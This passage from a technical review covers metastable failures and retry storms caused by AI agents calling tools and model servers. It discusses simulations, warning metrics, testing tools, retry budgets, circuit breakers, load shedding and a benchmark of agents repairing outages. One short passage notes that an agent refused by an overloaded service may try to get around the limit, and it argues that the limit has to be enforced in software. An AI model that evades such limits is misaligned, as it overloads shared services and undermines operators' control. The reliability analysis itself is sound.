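Each extra request adds one round until the spike reaches ten. From then on, three retries replace the three completed requests in every round. An engineer who tested spikes of six to nine would see a steady trend that gives no sign of the change at ten.

Lu and colleagues found a similar threshold in simulation. After arrivals doubled, their servers stayed healthy even when later arrivals were as high as 0.9 times the overload rate, but after arrivals quadrupled, the servers stayed stuck even at a fifth of that rate. For Valse and Jannesari's real servers, the threshold lay between 40 and 60 extra sessions.

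The kind of shock matters too, because a server that passes a test with extra sessions may still fail when its tools slow down. When Valse and Jannesari slowed tools for 15 minutes, delays of 30 seconds made one of three servers collapse, but delays of 10 seconds did no lasting harm.

### A map of surges and loads

Lu and colleagues simulated many combinations of load and surge size. Each surge lasted ten minutes and raised arrivals by between 25 and 300 percent. In a deployment with one processor reading prompts and three generating answers, a 300 percent surge caused a metastable failure when the load beforehand was half the overload rate. When the load was already close to the overload rate, a 50 percent surge was enough. A smaller deployment without extra cache memory failed after a surge of only 25 percent.

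Ordinary traffic can produce the smaller surges. In two recordings of arrivals at an Alibaba model service, thinned to what a single deployment would receive, the busiest ten minutes were 16 to 49 percent above the hourly average. Surges like these may be enough to trigger failure in a system running close to its overload rate. At half that rate, triggering failure takes a fourfold surge, which is much rarer but could happen if an outage at a competitor sends its customers over.

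The map's accuracy depends on the simulator's. In six test runs that Lu and colleagues had not used to tune the simulator, simulated goodput was within 2 to 12 percent of the real figure. With other sessions and control methods, the errors were sometimes much larger, in one case a factor of 2.6. The general shape of the map follows from the feedback loop, but an operator should confirm the boundary for a particular server with a few real shocks.

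### Metrics that gave little warning

Operators commonly watch utilisation, queue length and memory use to decide when to add machines or refuse work. All three showed ample headroom before the surge in Lu and colleagues' main experiment.

The cache spared the server almost all of the prompt reading, so utilisation was low and calls hardly had to queue. Measured memory use included only conversations with a call in progress, not those whose agents were waiting for a tool. These idle conversations also need room in the cache, and they can accumulate while memory use looks normal. The memory of the processor that generates answers became 97 percent full only after the surge, when about two thirds of it was reserved for calls whose prompts the server had not yet read.

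A more useful figure is the ratio of the combined length of all open conversations, including idle ones, to the size of the cache. As this ratio rose in the real runs, the hit rate at first fell only from 95 to 80 percent, then dropped to about 30 percent when the conversations reached roughly twice the size of the cache.

Even this figure isn't enough to tell whether a server is healthy or has collapsed. In simulation, when conversations added up to 1.6 or 1.7 times the size of the cache, servers that had stayed healthy found 81 to 93 percent of their prompt tokens in it. Servers that had collapsed earlier found only 26 to 37 percent with the same amount of open work, because the cache no longer held the right conversations. An operator also has to watch the hit rate, but the failure may have begun by the time it drops.

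### Tools for choosing the shocks

Engineers can't try every combination of queue size, timeout, load and shock on a real service, since a single stress test can take a day or more to set up and run. Isaacs and colleagues, who mostly work at Amazon Web Services, reduce the number of tests with a series of increasingly realistic tools:

| Tool | What it represents | Time for one analysis |
|---|---|---|
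| Markov chain | Average rates of arrivals, completions and retries | Seconds |
| Simulator | Individual requests, queues and timers | Minutes |
| Emulator | Production communication software, with a service that only sleeps | Hours |
| Stress test | The real service | Hours or more |

An engineer describes the service in a few lines of Python that give its queue size, number of workers, processing time, timeout and retry limit. The engineer can then use the Markov chain to search thousands of settings, and check its predictions with a few dozen simulator runs. Only the most informative cases are tested on the emulator and the real service.

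In the Markov chain model, the server with 150 places in its queue had its tipping point at about 40 waiting requests, with at least 30 more due for a retry. The simple estimate was a little higher, at 50 waiting requests.

In the end, the service's operators receive a single set of settings and loads that should make the real service fail. Isaacs and colleagues report that operators find it valuable just to be able to cause one metastable failure on demand, but concede that the earlier results have little practical value until tests on the real service confirm them. The Markov chain becomes less accurate as retries multiply the work, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding retry storms. So far the team has simulated up to three services that depend on one another.

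Haeberlen and his co-authors test more exhaustively. They model a system as tokens, each standing for a unit of work, that move between queues. Besides queues, a model can contain only parts that create tokens at a steady rate, copy them, or subtract one stream from another to represent competition for a resource. For every state the system can reach, a program can then start one copy of the model in that state and another empty, and follow both through all possible inputs. If the copies end up in the same state, they behave identically from then on. By the paper's definition, the first copy's starting state is metastable if some repeating input can keep the two copies' outputs different forever.

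This search also finds triggers like their sequence of five units followed by four. But each added queue multiplies the number of states and the number of pairs of states to compare, and the ten-place retry model already has up to 11 × 4 × 4 = 176 states and about 31,000 pairs. Haeberlen and his co-authors call their examples toys and have no tested method for deriving such a model from a real system. They suggest fitting a model to the diagnostic data that large systems already record.

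Both approaches require the engineer to state in advance how callers react to a failure. The engineer can find this rule in a conventional client's code, but has to measure how agents react, and their reaction may change as the overload develops.

### A test with live agents

Researchers can make such a measurement without a large data centre. They can build a stand-in tool that gives correct answers from a fixed collection and has no effects outside the test, and set its capacity low enough for a few hundred agents to overload it.

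Suppose the tool can answer 10 calls a second and keeps working on calls after the agents have given up on them. A new agent starts a task every two seconds, however slow the tool is. Each task takes 12 calls, so the normal load is 6 calls a second, or 60 percent of capacity. If an agent takes five seconds to choose each call and the tool takes one second to answer, a task lasts 72 seconds and about 36 agents are active at a time.

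The client library and the tool wrapper never retry in this test, so every repeated call comes from a model. The model servers need plenty of spare capacity, because losing their prefix cache could otherwise cause a separate collapse.

The shock is an outage during which the tool accepts calls but answers none. Calls time out after 30 seconds. The lasting effect depends on what the agents do next:

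- **They never give up.** Each agent sends a call about every 35 seconds, so it takes 350 agents to use up the tool's capacity. After a ten-minute outage, 336 agents are waiting and new ones keep starting. The queue holds about 3,200 calls, more than five minutes of work, so every new call times out and the tool stays overloaded.
- **They give up after two failed calls.** Only about 35 agents are waiting at any time, and they send one call a second. The tool clears most of its queue within a minute or two.

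A two-minute outage should be harmless in both cases. It would leave a backlog of at most 96 agents and 23 seconds of work, so the next calls would get answers before the timeout. Researchers could test outages of 2, 5, 10 and 20 minutes to see where live agents fall between the two extremes.

The runs at each length would differ in the following ways:

| Run | Outage | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
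| Live agents | Yes | Whether the tool recovers |
| Live agents with the same tasks and starting times | No | Whether the tool would have become overloaded anyway |
| Live agents whose sessions end at the first failed call | Yes | Whether the tool recovers when no agent can retry or replan |
| Recorded calls from the run without an outage | Yes | What waiting alone does |

A ten-minute outage postpones about 3,600 calls. With spare capacity for 4 calls a second, the tool should need about 15 minutes to catch up, so an hour of observation is enough for a first test. The researchers could count the tool as recovered once 98 percent of calls get an answer on time in each of three successive five-minute windows and the number of active agents is again close to the twin's. If neither figure has improved between the last two 20-minute windows, they would count it as stuck.

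Two live agents with the same task won't make exactly the same calls, so the twin is a looser match than on a server that receives recorded calls, and the test has to be repeated. After three runs without a collapse, the collapse rate could still be as high as 63 percent, by the same calculation as for the 50 stuck servers. After ten, it could still be as high as 26 percent. A run with ten minutes of steady load, a ten-minute outage and an hour of observation involves 2,400 sessions. At 50,000 tokens per session, the low end of *HiveMind*'s estimate, each run uses 120 million tokens, which may be one reason nobody has published such a test.

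A second version could add a substitute tool with the same capacity and 6 calls a second of scripted traffic. If the agents moved more than two thirds of their calls there during the outage, they would overload the substitute too. The researchers could then see whether agents return to the first tool after it recovers, and how quickly.

Replayed sessions can't answer these questions, because the list of calls is fixed in advance and the agents can't replan. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, each recorded call goes out once the previous one has finished and the recorded pause has passed. The experiments are good evidence of how waiting affects a cache, but a replayed agent makes the same number of calls however slow or faulty the tool is. Comparing calls per session between live and replayed runs after the same outage would show how much load the agents' decisions add or remove.

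## Preventing and ending these failures

Engineers can interrupt the feedback loop behind a retry storm at several points:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backoff and jitter | When retries go out | Callers wait longer |
| Retry budget | How many retries go out | Some calls fail that a retry would have saved |
| Circuit breaker | Whether callers contact the service at all | Calls that would have worked fail too |
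| Load shedding | How much work the service accepts | Some users get errors |
| First attempts before retries | Which work the service does first | Callers have to mark their retries |
| Restart and gradual readmission | The backlog that has already built up | Most users lose service for a time |

### Waiting longer between retries

Exponential backoff makes callers wait longer after each failure, and jitter randomizes the waits so that callers don't all retry at once. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability, recommends both for every automatic retry.

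Backoff works well against a short overload. In *What is Backoff For?*, Brooker (2022) argues that when an overload lasts longer than callers are willing to wait, backoff helps only if it reduces the total work. It doesn't reduce the work on a website with a million customers who each visit about once a day, because arriving customers don't know that earlier ones have backed off.

When the database with a capacity of 300 queries a second and a load of 280 stalls for ten seconds, queries time out for about 135 seconds in all, even if nobody retries, and about 37,800 of them fail. If each failed query leads to one retry, the database has to fit those retries into its spare capacity of 20 queries a second, which takes more than half an hour. Callers that back off for a minute or two return much too soon and overload it again.

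Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that exponential backoff ends the retry storm in their model. But the callers in this model accept late answers and drop retries they no longer need, and the waits between retries can grow until the server has caught up. Real programs usually cap the wait, and AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* points out that all callers then retry constantly at the capped rate. AWS therefore also limits the number of retries.

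Backoff suits agents that make one call at a time, because delaying a retry also delays every later call in the session. In Brooker's simulations, backoff was very effective with a limited number of such callers and had almost no effect with an unlimited number. An agent that sends many calls in parallel acts like many callers, and backoff in existing sessions doesn't stop new ones from arriving.

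Long backoffs on many tool calls could also burden the model server by keeping sessions open, as the slow tools did in Valse and Jannesari's experiment.

### Limiting the number of retries

Google's *Handling Overload* describes a limit on attempts per request and a retry budget for each client. A client tries each request at most three times, and it stops all retries once they make up 10 percent of its requests. When a data centre refuses most requests, the attempt limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its original volume, while the two limits together hold it to about 1.1 times.

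According to the earlier bound, a service whose traffic can grow by a factor of 1.1 is safe up to 91 percent of capacity. The database runs at 93 percent, so if retries added 10 percent to its traffic, it would receive 308 queries a second and stay overloaded.

A token bucket can be stricter. Each retry uses a token, and each successful call adds, for example, a tenth of one. If every call times out, no tokens are added, so retries stop once the bucket is empty, and the load on the database returns to 280 queries a second. AWS added a token bucket to its software development kit in 2016, although its version keeps retrying at a fixed rate when the bucket is empty. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the default mode now includes a retry quota, and an optional mode can also delay first attempts.

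Token buckets limit retries less effectively when many small callers each keep their own. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated the same traffic from 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With more clients, each made too few calls to use up its initial tokens, and the result was close to retrying without a budget. Agent sessions are also small callers. If each session starts with ten tokens and makes 12 calls, it can retry nearly all of them. Agents should share one budget, for instance in the gateway that forwards their calls, as the clients in Zhang and Wang's experiment did.

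tianpan.co (2026) suggests measuring an agent's budget in tokens of text instead of attempts, because resending a 50,000-token context costs a model server far more than resending one of 2,000. This makes sense for model calls, though a working prefix cache narrows the difference. For a search tool, which never receives the context, the number of requests is the better measure.

Google and AWS both advise retrying at only one layer. At Google, that is the layer directly above the overloaded service. Each request carries a count of its attempts, and a server that sees many repeated attempts can reply "overloaded; don't retry", which stops the higher layers from retrying too. In an agent program, the tool wrapper is a reasonable place for retries, with the client library's retries switched off. The model is a further layer above the wrapper, and it may call the tool again despite that reply.

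### Stopping calls to a failing service

A circuit breaker counts recent failures. When the count exceeds a threshold, it returns an immediate error for every call without contacting the service. After a while, it lets a few calls through to test whether the service has recovered.

Brooker (2022) argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that circuit breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. For example, a database might store names from A to H on one machine and the rest on others. If the first machine is overloaded, an open breaker also blocks requests for Jane's and Tracy's records, which are on machines that still work. AWS adds that breakers make a system switch between two modes, which is hard to test, and that they can lengthen recovery. A milder variant blocks retries but not first attempts.

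With agents, a breaker can also push too much load onto a substitute. Take the two search services from the earlier example, each receiving 60 calls a second with a capacity of 90, and suppose the first fails half of its calls. If agents move 57 percent of the failed calls to the second service, it receives 77 a second, which it can handle. If a breaker blocks every call to the first service and the same share moves, the second receives 94 a second and is overloaded.

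### Refusing work early

Limits in the callers' software protect a service only if all callers have them. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that fixing the retry behaviour of mobile apps can take weeks, because users have to install the update. A service therefore needs its own load shedding.

In the simplest form of load shedding, the server returns an error whenever more than a set number of requests are in progress. For steady traffic, Google also recommends short queues that hold at most half as many requests as the server has workers. Gmail often uses servers with no queue, which pass requests to other servers when all their workers are busy.

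Refusals aren't free. If a request needs only a quick lookup in memory, refusing it costs the server almost as much as answering it, and a server can become overloaded just by refusing. Google therefore has its clients hold back some requests themselves. Each client counts the requests its application attempted over the last two minutes and the requests the server accepted. It then drops new requests with the probability

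(attempted − K × accepted) / (attempted + 1),

or zero if this is negative. Google usually sets K to 2. A client with 1,000 attempts and 300 acceptances drops about 40 percent of new requests before they reach the network. The method works poorly for clients that call only occasionally, so for agents it also belongs in a shared gateway.

The choice of which calls to refuse matters more with agents, because their calls depend on one another. If a service refuses a tenth of all calls at random, a session with 12 calls has a 28 percent chance of avoiding a refusal. The other 72 percent of sessions either create extra work or waste the calls they have already made. Refusing a tenth of new sessions instead would leave the rest undisturbed. Google's servers give every request one of four levels of importance, automatically pass that level to all the requests it causes, and refuse the least important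 requests first. An operator could use such levels to rank calls from sessions already under way above calls from new ones. On a model server that has already lost its cache, however, limiting new sessions was rarely enough, and some of the old sessions had to pause.

### Changing the order of work

Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose serving first attempts before retries, but Google deliberately treats the two alike. Usually only a few of its machines are overloaded, so a refused request that is retried immediately will probably reach a machine with room. Prioritizing first attempts makes more sense when the whole service is overloaded and trying another machine is unlikely to help. It is also harder to do when agents reword their queries.

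A service can also avoid work that will finish too late. Google recommends that each request carry its deadline through every service it reaches. If a caller allows 30 seconds and the first server uses seven, the next server receives a deadline 23 seconds away and can stop working when it passes. An agent's tool call can pass through several services, and without a shared deadline the last of them may still be working long after the agent has stopped waiting.

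### Restarting and readmitting traffic

Once a service is stuck, cutting traffic to slightly below its old level may not help much. In Google's example, a service was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still working, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the other servers can stay up.

Google recommends first fixing the trigger, for instance by adding capacity. Operators then cut traffic until the crashes stop, if necessary to one percent of normal. Once most servers are healthy, they raise traffic gradually, which gives caches time to fill. Restarting servers can clear stuck requests and memory problems, but operators should find the cause first and start with only a few servers. If the cause is an empty cache, restarting more servers makes the outage worse.

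For agents, the operator should readmit whole sessions rather than individual calls, because refusing calls at random is wasteful. Restarting the agents is riskier than restarting the service, because restarted agents may repeat calls they already completed.

### Limits outside the model

Most of these remedies refuse or delay calls, which they can do for agents as well as for other callers. But an agent may respond to a refusal by replanning, and tianpan.co's *The Retry Storm Problem in Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that each round of reasoning also uses more tokens. Replanning is often the right response, since many errors come from a wrong input. When the service is overloaded, however, replanning after a refusal creates more work, and the agent may try to get around the limit.

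An instruction in the prompt to stop after three attempts is therefore not a reliable limit. The software that sends the calls has to enforce the limit.

That software also has to count calls across the whole task. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Retried Its Way Past Your Rate Limit* (2026) describes a gateway that counts one user request when the agent makes thirty model calls. A limit on repeats of the same call also misses retries when the agent rewords its query each time.

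Suppose a task normally takes 12 calls, and the gateway stops it after 18. Whatever the model does, the task can make at most 1.5 times its usual number of calls. But this limit doesn't protect every tool equally. If four of the 12 calls normally go to one search service, and the agent spends all 18 there, that service receives 4.5 times its usual load. By the earlier bound, the service is then safe only if its usual load is below 22 percent of capacity. Also limiting each task to six search calls raises that threshold to 67 percent.

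If a task is limited to 18 calls, the count has to carry over when an orchestrator restarts the task or an agent hands part of it to a helper. Otherwise, starting the task three times would allow 54 calls. The limit also stops tasks that need more than 18 calls, after they have used most of the resources they needed to finish. Developers can reduce this waste by basing the limit on records of successful tasks and by saving partial results.

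### AWS's advice for agent systems

AWS's 2026 guidance for agent systems includes many of these measures. Its *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* advises developers to classify a failure before reacting to it. It recommends retrying temporary errors with backoff, jitter and a retry budget, using a fallback for persistent errors, and referring the rest to people. It also recommends that workflows save each stage's output so that a late failure doesn't force a complete restart.

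AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends a circuit breaker, or automatic cutoff, for every outside service. In its example, the breaker blocks a tool when half of its calls fail within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row, then tests it again 30 seconds later. For the task as a whole, AWS recommends a maximum number of rounds and a token budget for each session, enforced at the gateway rather than in the application's code. It also recommends budgets per task and per day. To control spending, it recommends slowing sustained heavy use and stopping single sessions that run out of control.

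AWS presents no measurements showing that this advice prevents metastable failures among agents, and much of the advice relies on products that AWS sells. AWS calls cutoffs the most effective control against cascading failure, but in an older article on retries it describes the drawbacks of cutoffs and prefers a token bucket. It doesn't compare the two for agents.

How quickly the example thresholds trigger the cutoff also depends on whether each agent counts its own timeouts or all agents share one count. With a 30-second timeout, an agent that makes one call at a time needs two and a half minutes to record five timeouts, and many sessions will end before that. A cutoff shared by all agents could record five within a second.

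AWS recommends keeping the order of fallback tools in a central registry, which makes the order easy to change. But when the first tool fails, all agents turn to the same second choice and could overload it, a risk AWS doesn't discuss. Operators need to check that the substitute can handle the extra calls, or limit how many calls may move to it.

### Deferring actions that destabilise other parts

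Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose, as a design rule, that a component should put off any action that could destabilise another part of the system until the whole system is stable, and should treat the action as tentative so that the component can still drop it. They call a system metastable-fault-tolerant if it always recovers from a given kind of shock even though the dangerous cycle remains.

The second half of the rule is essential because retries that are only delayed still arrive and can overload the server again, as in the database example. Callers avoid that extra load by canceling a waiting retry once the server answers the original request.

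The gaming platform's redesigned cluster manager follows this rule by waiting until a replacement is running before it sends a silent server the sleep command. If no idle server is available, it leaves the silent one active and keeps looking.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the method a modest first step because they have applied it only to models of systems. Engineers can sometimes remove the dangerous cycle altogether, but they often have to see a failure before they can find the cycle.

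For agents, the rule would mean waiting to start replacement helpers or switch tools until the services involved are no longer overloaded, and cancelling these steps if the original call succeeds. For example, a coordinator could queue a second helper but start it only when the tool has spare capacity. Knowing when the system is stable is difficult. The cluster manager can use a fixed delay because it knows roughly how long a server takes to wake. An agent that calls services run by several companies has no similar estimate, and its operator can see only part of the load.

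### Agents as repairers

Operators increasingly use agents to diagnose and repair failures. One of the metastable problems in *SREGym*, a benchmark for such agents, is a hotel booking application that times out calls after 50 milliseconds and retries them up to 30 times. The benchmark sends the application 3,000 requests a second and briefly takes away processor time, which starts a retry storm. With up to 31 attempts per request, the earlier bound would guarantee recovery only if the application could handle 93,000 attempts a second.

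The tests covered Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, with three runs per problem and models from early 2026. None of the agents worked out the interaction behind a metastable failure. Codex once found the resource constraint but dismissed the application's settings as a side effect. The agents generally settled on the first plausible anomaly, even when they had seen evidence of the real cause.

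An agent doesn't always need the right diagnosis to restore service. Across all 90 problems, repairs succeeded in 22 to 62 percent of the runs with a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent and on whether the benchmark added unrelated disturbances. A command that restarts services accounted for 29 to 40 percent of the changes Claude Code and Codex made. A restart can end a retry storm by emptying the queues. But if the agent leaves the 50-millisecond timeout and the 30 retries in place, the next shortage of processor time can start another storm.
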